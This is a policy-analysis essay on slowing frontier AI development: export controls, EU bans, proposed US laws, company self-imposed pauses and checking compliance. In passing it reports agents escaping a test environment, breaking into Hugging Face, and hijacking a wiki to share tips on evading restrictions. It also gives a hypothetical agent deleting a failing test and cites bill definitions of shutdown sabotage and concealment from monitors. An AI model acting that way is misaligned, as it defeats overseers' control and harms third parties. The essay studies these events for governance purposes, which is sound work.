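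Whoever controlled the licenses could shut down other people's data centers, and so could a hacker who stole the keys. Foreign buyers would have good reason to worry about both. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance in general can expose private or commercially sensitive information and concentrate power.

Location checks are closer to being used than expiring licenses. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. Expiring licenses would probably need new chips that resist tampering by their owners, so the licenses would not restrict the millions of chips already in use. The November 2026 rule instead requires exporters, foundries and data centers to investigate who their customers are and who owns them.

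### Does denial calm a race or feed it?

Denying a rival advanced chips restricts only that rival, whereas a shared training ceiling restricts everyone. In the two-country race described earlier, denial would prevent your rival from rushing. You would then wait too in the stag hunt, but you would still rush in the prisoner's dilemma, where you trust your own engineers more. Denial gives you time to be careful but doesn't require you to use it. A ceiling that binds both countries makes you wait in either case.

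A lead over China also does nothing about the race among American companies. Anthropic's *2028* makes three policy recommendations: close loopholes in chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. None would slow American developers. In September, Amodei proposed a plan that would slow them. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He hopes to do this without giving up the American lead.

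Anthropic's argument for a large lead is that companies in a close race will feel pressure to release models without proper safety measures, and that governments will be reluctant to regulate them. It also expects China to be more willing to make a deal on safety if the United States is far ahead. Critics think denial makes the rivalry more hostile. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman has room for both effects. When both teams know each other's capabilities,

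probability of disaster = 1 − lead / enmity

or zero if the lead is larger than the enmity. The leader can take precautions up to the point where its rival would find it worthwhile to overtake by cutting corners, and a more hostile rival will cut more. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60%. If chip controls double the lead, the risk falls to 20%. If they also double the enmity, it goes back up to 60%.

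Nobody has measured how much hostility the controls cause. Analysts told CNA that the latest curbs would test the fragile détente between the United States and China (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). On the day the November rule took effect, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on friendly terms but left their disputes over chips unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). According to BigGo Finance, they also agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). If so, tighter controls have not made agreement impossible, though the term "guardrails" is very vague.

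Another objection is that denying China advanced chips encourages it to make its own. Anthropic answers, fairly, that China was already spending heavily on this years before the controls. But the controls could still have had an effect, since Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, Huawei won't catch up before 2030, so the objection is stronger for people who expect the dangerous period to come later. If China eventually has a complete supply chain of its own, the United States will lose its leverage, and a treaty that depends on a few suppliers will be harder to enforce.

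Chips could also be part of a bargain, as in MIRI's draft treaty. The current controls let the United States offer China more chips in return for a shared limit. But US policy has changed so often that Chinese leaders may doubt a promise of steady supply.

Smuggling also makes a bargain harder, because the parties would have to agree on how much compute each already has. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If China had that many extra chips in a single cluster, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over a day.

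## Permits, blocked releases and bans on kinds of system

Chip controls limit what developers can buy. Governments can also ban harmful uses of AI, the release of dangerous models, or whole classes of system without restricting chips. Europe already bans some uses. In the United States, powers to block dangerous models and a ban on superintelligence exist mainly as bills, although the government has stopped one company's models using a law written for another purpose.

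### Bans on uses

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans selling or using AI systems for certain practices. Since February 2025, these have included social scoring, indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of employees or students, except for medical or safety reasons. Since December 2, 2026, the ban has also covered "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI systems that generate sexual images of children. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

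These bans are option limits, since no fee or safety test makes social scoring legal. But they remove almost none of the options that matter in a race between frontier developers. A company that can't sell emotion recognition to employers can still train a larger model than its rivals. The Act also exempts military systems and most research and testing done before a product reaches the market.

A ban on a use works best when the harm comes from that use and lawmakers can describe it in advance. Loss of control doesn't fit this pattern. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and regulators generally want companies to run such tests.

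Under the AI Act, if the European Commission has serious concerns about a general-purpose model, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that had to withdraw a model would lose its European customers for that model, but could still use it to build the next one.

### What American state laws forbid

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. Amodei classes all three as transparency legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models at release, and notify the state of serious incidents. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, but the law gives the state no power to stop that use.

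SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punishing employees who report dangers. Developers must also follow their own published frameworks. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that can help make a bioweapon, releasing one is illegal, with a fine of up to $1 million. But the company chooses what to put in the framework, and can change it later if it publishes its reasons.

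Stricter state proposals have failed. California's SB 1047 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, then dropped it in amendments agreed with the governor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state laws that follow existing industry practice have passed, while more demanding ones have not.

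The laws may also cover fewer models than lawmakers expected, since most 2026 Claude models did not exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes.

### A recall under export law

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government believed it had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

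The order relied on export controls, which govern who may receive a technology, not whether it is safe. It therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, limiting internal use as well as sales, but didn't stop American employees from using either model to build a successor. That would have been a strange omission if the government had been worried about loss of control.

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the United States now had the power to stop a frontier model but had not settled who should decide, on what evidence, or how the public would know that the decision was justified. Several proposals address these questions.

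### A power to block

Two days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers. He had previously preferred transparency laws because detailed rules written too early can miss the real dangers. He wrote that Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary policies, and that a fixed list of requirements could easily take up 95% of the effort while mattering very little.

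Anthropic (2026) filled in the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An independent evaluator would examine four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. A government agency could act in any of four situations:

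- the developer has not published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was not qualified or not independent
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, lawmakers could make the agency go to court first, or bar it from acting on its own judgment of the risk.

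By October, Anthropic was circulating a narrower draft bill in Congress, and the draft leaked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft dropped automated research, the fourth risk in June, as a reason to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

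Critics compared this unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from three Republicans and three Democrats in the House of Representatives. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary would not need a court's permission first. Provisional orders would last about 45 days and final ones up to 90, with possible renewal, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

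Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer objected that Anthropic's draft made a dangerous model much harder to block and set no standards for evaluators. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it said was "not precise enough", but that doesn't answer Hashim's objections. The June framework offers a better defense by suggesting emergency measures that would take effect at once and lapse if a court did not uphold them. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders without making the government wait for a ruling while a model was spreading.

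Amodei changed his position again in November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that he wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, not only before release. He also wants the government to be able to halt advanced AI development temporarily, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. In June he had written that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, and might then need stricter rules. His November proposals suggest he now thinks that point is closer.

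Federal bills could also weaken state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, considered the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. California's proposed cap on research compute appears to fall outside those three areas.

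### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would make large AI companies maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things, but only after an incident. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), there are four kinds of incident:

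- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it
- unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended

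The last definition is very broad. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug and the agent deletes the test that reveals the bug, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal. But the bill requires any order to be proportionate, so the Secretary probably could not shut down a whole model over one deleted test.

None of the four counts if it happens during "structured testing". The exemption is sensible, since companies should be free to provoke bad behavior in a laboratory, but it makes it unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would count. OpenAI could say that the attack began in a test, and the government could reply that the test stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet.

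The bill might also miss many internal models. It covers a company that offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means each model separately, a prototype that a company never releases is exempt, and so is a new model in its first year. If it means the company's AI products as a whole, both may be covered. The Secretary would have to update the definition every year and could use an update to close the gap.

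Another test is whether the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at market prices. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. That number will rise as compute gets cheaper, so the bill could exempt increasingly capable models, which is presumably the opposite of what its sponsors want.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order but would have to obey it in the meantime. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year, and the Attorney General could also take it to court.

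| | Who decides | What the government must show | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's June framework** | An agency, possibly through a court | Missing or poor evaluations, or a significant risk of catastrophe | Deployment |
| **Anthropic's October draft** | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Release or use |
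| **FRONTIER Act** | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | Operation of a covered system |

### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. It would permanently ban a class of system, however careful the developer. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted at the time that the full text was not yet public and that support was unclear. The bill has not become law.

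*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

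The ban also covers precursor traits, which are abilities that might appear before full superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes the example of "subverting shutdown commands" and compares the penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning it would be dissolved.

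A separate part of the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk describes the regulator as a cabinet-level agency. If its reviews were binding, companies would then work under something like a permit system for models short of superintelligence. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, because its aim, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world.

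Critics say the first definition is far too broad. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. The summary doesn't specify which people to compare a model with, or how many kinds of work make a broad range. A model might, for example, beat the average person at 85 of 100 kinds of intellectual work, the average professional at 50 and the best living expert at 10. That model looks illegal if compared with the average person, but probably not if compared with the best experts. Amodei writes that AI is already surpassing people "in domain after domain", so the choice of comparison group may decide whether existing products are legal.

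The second definition is closer to what people fear, but harder to test. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so the regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities. Precursor traits help because a company can test for some of them before a system is able to do much harm. But banning these traits discourages developers from looking hard for them, since a developer that searches thoroughly for shutdown resistance is more likely to find evidence that its own model is illegal. A regulator with the power to run its own tests could reduce this problem.

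A developer may also learn only after training that its system has a banned ability. A ban on abilities therefore works better with a training ceiling or a pause that stops the developer earlier. In the first years, the temporary pause would probably slow developers more than the permanent ban would.

### When does AI research become self-improvement?

Casar has since made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Recursive self-improvement seems easier to define than superintelligence because it concerns what companies do rather than how clever their models are. But companies already use AI to improve AI in many small ways, so a ban would have to specify when this becomes illegal.

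At the least automated end of AI development, an engineer lets a model finish a line of code. Further along, agents write whole programs for the engineer to check, or they suggest, run and interpret experiments while a researcher decides what to pursue. At the most automated end, agents choose the design of the next model, train it and hand the work over to it without anybody's approval. Most people would call the last case recursive self-improvement and the first ordinary programming, but they would disagree about the middle, which is where frontier developers now are.

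A law could require a person to approve every change. If agents propose 4,000 changes a day and 20 reviewers each work eight hours, the reviewers can spend an average of 2.4 minutes on each change. The company would comply with the law, but its reviewers might understand very little of what they approved.

A limit on the share of work that AI may do is not much better. Suppose agents take over a share *f* of the steps in AI research, measured by how long people used to spend on them, and do them *k* times as fast. If the steps have to follow one another, then

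overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

With agents that are 100 times as fast as people, the results are:

| Share of the work that agents do | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 17 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

The last few percent of research to be automated matter most, because the people still doing that work become the bottleneck. This supports Amodei's focus on full self-improvement. It also means that a small error in measuring the automated share could hide a large difference in speed. A regulator would have to tell 95% from 99%, although there is no agreed way to divide research into steps. Actual speed-ups would be lower than these shares imply, because experiments also need time and chips.

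A law could instead rely on direct measurements of the speed-up, which companies are already trying to make. Constantin notes that Anthropic recently said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If a law banned everything above that threshold, Anthropic might already have to stop. But to measure the speed-up, a company has to estimate how fast it would be without AI, and that estimate becomes less reliable as its staff forget how to work that way.

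The waiting periods in Amodei's proposal and in California's SB 27 depend partly on the date a model finished training, which inspectors can check more easily than a speed-up. But SB 27 still has to define which research counts as automated and which improvements count as major.

The FRONTIER Act avoids a definition by letting the Secretary of Commerce decide when a danger is imminent. This works well for surprises but poorly for gradual change. If each new model makes research 20% faster, research will be about six times as fast after ten models, although no single step looks like an emergency. There might never be a point when the risk is imminent and the Secretary still has plenty of time to act.

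No definition will be precise, but lawmakers can choose which mistakes they prefer. A broad ban that exempts listed activities, such as finding security flaws, would still stop some harmless research. A narrow ban that covers only listed activities would let companies reorganize their work to avoid it. The broad ban makes more sense to people who think self-improvement could get out of control within months, and the narrow ban to people who expect years of warning.

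### Racing without releasing

Suppose two companies expect to finish new models a month apart, and each needs a permit to release its model. If every review takes three months, both models come out three months later, still a month apart, so the second company has as much reason to hurry as before.

A review does change the race if careless companies fail it. Suppose a company can save a month by skipping tests, but a rejection would cost it four months. If skipping the tests raises its chance of rejection by *p*, it gains on average only when

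1 month > 4*p* months, so *p* < 25%

Competent evaluators can therefore make rushing unprofitable. This works best against dangers that begin when the public gets access, such as customers using a model to plan attacks. A company that wants a model mainly for its own research still gains the month by rushing, whatever the evaluators later decide.

Blocking a release takes away revenue, but may not be enough to stop a company from building the model. Imagine that a model costs $3 billion to build, would earn $5 billion from customers, and would speed up the company's own research enough to be worth another $4 billion. Even if the company knew that the government would block the release, it would still gain $1 billion by building the model. Over several generations of models, the lost revenue would leave less money for chips and data centers. That would slow a company that depends on revenue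 from customers more than it would slow a state project or a company with rich backers.

A blocked release could speed up research in the short run, because the chips that would have served the new model to customers are free for other work. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example moved all its customer compute into capability research before making any cuts, its research compute would rise by 30%. A real company would keep selling older models, so the increase would be smaller, but nothing prevents such an increase without a research cap.

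Rivals abroad would also find an unreleased model harder to distill, since they couldn't query it, and this could lengthen the leading country's lead. The public would lose the scrutiny of customers and independent researchers, who often find problems that a developer missed. Competitors would have to guess what a company was using internally, and this kind of secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

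A block on one company's model also leaves its rivals free to continue with theirs. Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Under the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final one would last about four and a half months, long enough for the leader to fall behind. That risk gives each company a good reason to avoid an order, but once the leader is blocked, its rivals may hurry to take its place. If the danger comes from a method they all use, stopping one company won't remove it.

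Regulators could assess companies' models regularly instead of waiting for a release. Axios quotes a suggestion to assess each company's most capable models every quarter, whether or not the company plans to sell them. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, that of the best models would about double between quarterly assessments. If AI agents raised growth to 100-fold a year, it would more than triple, so the assessments would have to become more frequent as research sped up.

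## Limits that developers set for themselves

A company can hold back its own models without waiting for a law. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their most advanced training, and both acknowledged that this put them at a competitive disadvantage.

### Why a company would bind itself

Sometimes the company simply needs time for security or safety research, and can burn part of its lead to get it.

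A company may also want to influence its rivals. In the stag hunt described earlier, each side waits only if it puts the chance that the other will wait above about 46%. Suppose two companies are in that position, and your rival thinks there is a 40% chance that yours is cautious. It expects a cautious company to delay a risky training run with probability 80%, and a reckless one with probability 50%, since even reckless companies have security problems to fix. If you delay the run, Bayes' rule gives

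chance that you are cautious = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 52%

and your rival now does better by waiting. The signal works only because a reckless company is less likely to send it. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after it announced a training delay, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports. One day's trading in a newly listed stock proves little, but if investors reward delays, reckless companies will announce them too and rivals will learn less from them.

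A voluntary limit can be a trial run for a law. A company that waits two weeks before using its newest model for research learns which updates should count as a new model and what its researchers do in the meantime. Lifland values Anthropic's short waiting period partly as practice.

### The race to the top

Amodei defends setting an example by arguing that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones, which he calls a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

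This strategy works only if Anthropic stays near the front of AI development, because few researchers would turn down a leading company for one with outdated models. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leader, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still get others to improve. The disagreement depends partly on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back, which nobody has measured.

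The hiring effect is also likely to be stronger for safety tests than for pauses, because a company loses little by copying a rival's tests but would fall behind every company that didn't join a pause.

### What the company frameworks promise

Several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs if it has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. A footnote made an exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

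In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the general promise. Anthropic (2026) described the new policy as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes recommendations for the whole industry and separately commits the company to a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with some external review. If Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors, an appendix requires it to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is gone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, also includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

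*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow in practice. But it also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A promise to wait that depends on having a lead has another weakness. If two companies have both made it and are level, neither has to wait, even if each would gladly do so if the other did. Each could instead promise to wait if the other does, which would solve this, but competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

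Other companies' frameworks also refer to rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and must announce the adjustment publicly. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework present some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because those safeguards would do little good if only one company adopted them.

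OpenAI's framework faced a serious test in August 2026, when the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. The April 2025 version says that OpenAI should halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more limited response:

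- a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release
- a hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run, while smaller runs continued
- a stop to many Astra jobs until staff could move them to more secure systems, with safety research going first
- automated monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools, which added roughly 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work

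These restrictions were real, but OpenAI decided for itself how much to stop and when to resume, and it said in the same document that it would revise the framework.

### What Anthropic did in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei described three limits that Anthropic had placed on itself:

- **Training:** The company postponed the pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
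- **Research use:** After training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. It calls this an experiment.
- **Release:** The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, which are automated filters for dangerous requests.

Some press reports confused the first of these with the last. Johnson (2026) treats the six weeks as a release delay in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, but the model had not yet begun pretraining.

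Amodei said the training delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the parameters, which a thief could copy). No incident had prompted it, and he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

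The AI Futures Project's estimates are less favorable. Lifland reports that in the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

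A six-week delay achieves less than a two-week wait, mainly because Anthropic's research continues when pretraining stops. Staff and AI agents can keep looking for better methods and improving existing models, perhaps with some of the chips set aside for the postponed run. If methods improve threefold a year, a run that starts six weeks late also gets about 13% more out of the same compute.

The wait slows down the research itself, and it does so again with every new model. Suppose that AI agents do all of a company's research, that better models arrive continuously, and that research output would grow at a rate *g* without a wait. With a wait of length *w*, the research always relies on models that are older by *w*, so growth falls to a rate *r*, where

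*r* = *g* × e^(−*rw*)

If output would otherwise double every three months, a 14-day wait stretches each doubling to about 3.3 months. Four doublings then take about 13.2 months instead of 12, a delay of five weeks that grows with each further doubling. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because people and older models also do some of the research, but it explains why Lifland's estimate is larger for the later milestone.

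The estimate for the wait assumes that Anthropic will keep it up for the whole period, which the company has not promised. Counting the days lost also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose for the training delay. If the six weeks prevent someone from stealing the next model, they could matter far more than the two or three days lost would suggest.

The release pause guards against misuse by customers and does little to slow research. Anthropic came closer to slowing research when it limited employees' use of another frontier model while strengthening its monitoring and controls. According to Johnson, Amodei called both measures "costly delays".

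### OpenAI's call for shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until somebody settles these points, the proposal doesn't restrict anyone, including OpenAI.

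OpenAI does suggest a measure, perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is calculated from the cross-entropy loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Companies could compare their models if they used the same test text and corrected for the different ways the models divide it into tokens. But no known perplexity marks the point at which a model can automate AI research or escape human control. OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, so it would need other tests as well.

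OpenAI has also slowed development on its own. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". In its policy statement that month, OpenAI promised to keep slowing development "when necessary" but said that work inside individual laboratories would not be enough. It wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

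### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing American developers have to a common standard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the Accord isn't about superintelligence in particular.

The Accord advocates internal controls, audits, board oversight and something like the access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators, according to Amodei. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation later. None of these measures sets a maximum speed or size for AI development. The Accord could still make a later limit easier to introduce, since auditors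 and evaluators would already be inside the companies.

### How far one company can go

A company can do a lot by itself to reduce the dangers from its own models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's own systems, and better isolation of those systems would have prevented the attack whatever other companies were doing. This kind of restraint can survive in a competitive market because it also protects the company's reputation.

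Gaining time for the whole field is much harder. A company with a three-month lead can make about two six-week delays before a rival catches up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but that is several times the lead he believes any American company has. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. They disagree about whether the United States could slow down enough without an international agreement, but by either estimate, no company could provide enough time alone.

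This is why both companies ask governments to impose limits on all developers. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls racing ahead at all costs "absurd" given the stakes. Some employees at these companies reject competition as an excuse for continuing. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September rather than contribute to its race with OpenAI, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

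The companies' excuse is consistent with the stag hunt, but a company that only wanted to win could say the same. A better test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports strict rules that would also bind its rivals. Anthropic's record is mixed. It has called for a legal waiting period, but its October draft bill would have made dangerous models hard to block.

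## Checking compliance and punishing breaches

Anthropic and OpenAI both want limits that would bind their rivals too. A company can rely on such a limit only if someone can check whether its rivals comply and punish them if they don't.

### When obeying a limit makes things worse

Take the two-country race with Carlsmith's risk figures. If both countries rush, each gets 0.35. If they agree to a ban and you obey it while your rival secretly rushes, you get only 0.2. By your estimate, the risk of extinction also rises from 55% to 60%, because the more dangerous project is now certain to finish first. If your rival obeys with probability *q*, obeying is worth

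0.675*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)

to you, which is better than an open race only if *q* is above about 32%. In the version where each country trusts its own engineers more, an open race is worth 0.5, so *q* would have to be above 63%.

If nobody checks compliance, a ban also gives a government that never intended to comply a good reason to sign. In the second version, a country that signs the ban and secretly breaks it gets 0.8 as long as the other obeys, compared with 0.5 in an open race. An honest government that realizes this has a good reason not to sign.

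### What companies report about themselves

The cheapest check is to make companies report on themselves, as several state laws already do. Each company decides what goes into its reports, so they expose few secrets, but this control is also their main weakness. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

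OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But it had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which rogue agents hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on evading restrictions. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that outside researchers uncovered the omission.

A report can also be accurate and still give the wrong impression. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". If a legal limit had been set at a factor of two,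 a regulator with only the public version would have seen no reason to investigate.

After reading the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about the equivalent section of an earlier report, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. Regulators should therefore not rely too heavily on the staff surveys that California's SB 27 would make companies publish on the same subject.

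### Employees who speak up

Employees know things a company leaves out of its reports, such as whether managers told staff to log capability research as customer service. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with employees, legal protection for those who talk, and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute.

A large secret project is hard to keep secret because so many people have to stay silent. If *n* people know about a breach and each independently reports it with probability *p*, then

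chance that somebody reports it = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person who knows about a breach independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 78% when 50 people know and 14% when five do. Employees don't decide independently, though, since they share loyalties, fears and often stock in the company. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people need to know about any one project, so this check may get weaker when it matters most.

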